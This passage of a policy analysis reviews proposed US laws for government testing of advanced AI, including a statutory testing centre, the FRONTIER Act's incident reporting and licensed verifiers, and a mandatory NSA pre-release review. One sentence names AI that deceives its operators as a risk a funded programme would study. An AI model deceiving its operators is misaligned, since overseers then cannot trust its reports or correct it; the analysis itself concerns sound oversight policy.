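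The bill also provides no new money. The U.S. Congress' earlier *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years and required the department to hire and train at least 500 researchers. It included a programme to study risks such as AI that deceives its operators, but it relied on partnerships with companies and didn't oblige them to submit their models. The act's entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as defunct. A workable programme would need both the funding in the earlier act and the later bill's legal duty on companies to submit their models.

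Legisletter's *S. 2938* shows no action on the 2025 bill since the day the senators introduced it, when the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Its threshold would also be hard to update. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. This requirement would limit officials' power to extend the law to small developers. It could also leave the programme testing the wrong systems for years as training methods improve.

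### A law for the testing centre

The simplest remedy is to establish the centre in law, so that a minister can't abolish it by memo. The U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would do this. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, authorise funding through 2032, and limit how many "critical technical experts" the centre can hire. Obernolte proposed removing that limit but withdrew the amendment because nobody knew the right number.

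A legal basis makes the centre harder to close but doesn't by itself protect its findings. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the Commerce Secretary appoint the director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). That director could still face pressure from the secretary, who is responsible for promoting American business. The Pentagon's test office lost most of its staff even though its independence was set in law.

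The law would protect the centre's findings better if it also required publication. Congress could set a deadline for an unclassified summary of each evaluation and let officials remove details only for stated reasons. It could also entitle the scientists to send their full report to the relevant committees without White House approval. The law on nuclear weapons assessments protects the laboratory directors' reports in a similar way.

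OpenAI also supports a stronger CAISI. In June 2026 it published a plan for federal regulation, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) has commented on. The plan would give the centre a larger role and pass a federal law overriding the states' own AI laws. A single competent tester would save companies from satisfying many authorities. But if states lose their powers and the White House can silence the centre, the public could be less protected than before.

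### Reporting incidents and requiring review

The FRONTIER Act, by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, would address the problem that Hugging Face and Medicare exposed. It would require developers to report AI incidents, and the largest developers to hire private verifiers licensed by the government. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office, these verifiers could see unredacted records at any time and would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if they found an imminent catastrophic risk.

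The secretary could then order the developer to suspend work on the model or stop using it, even inside the company. Covering internal use matters because the Hugging Face attack came from an internal evaluation, which a review before public release could easily miss. The verifiers would still have the conflict of interest that Scholl describes if developers could choose and pay them.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want to make the NSA's review compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November. Developers would have to give the agency access to a covered model, or a substantially modified version of one, before releasing it. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers. Developers would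 generally have to carry out its recommendations before release.

Gottheimer argues that private testers don't have the capacity or security clearances to replace the government. He is probably right about classified threats, especially nuclear ones. His bill would solve the problem of refusal and cover biological weapons, which the executive order leaves out. But it would give a secretive agency more power without adding an outside check.

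If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This protects companies from endless delay, but an agency with too few testers would approve dangerous systems by default. A better rule might allow release after a missed deadline only for models below some level of risk, though officials would have to judge a model's risk before they finished testing it.

Whether any of this becomes law depends on the Congress that meets in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, her Republican partner. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also lists Senator Mark Warner's plan for a NIST-led testing process, which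 would return the main role to a civilian body. If President Trump vetoed such a bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, including as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.
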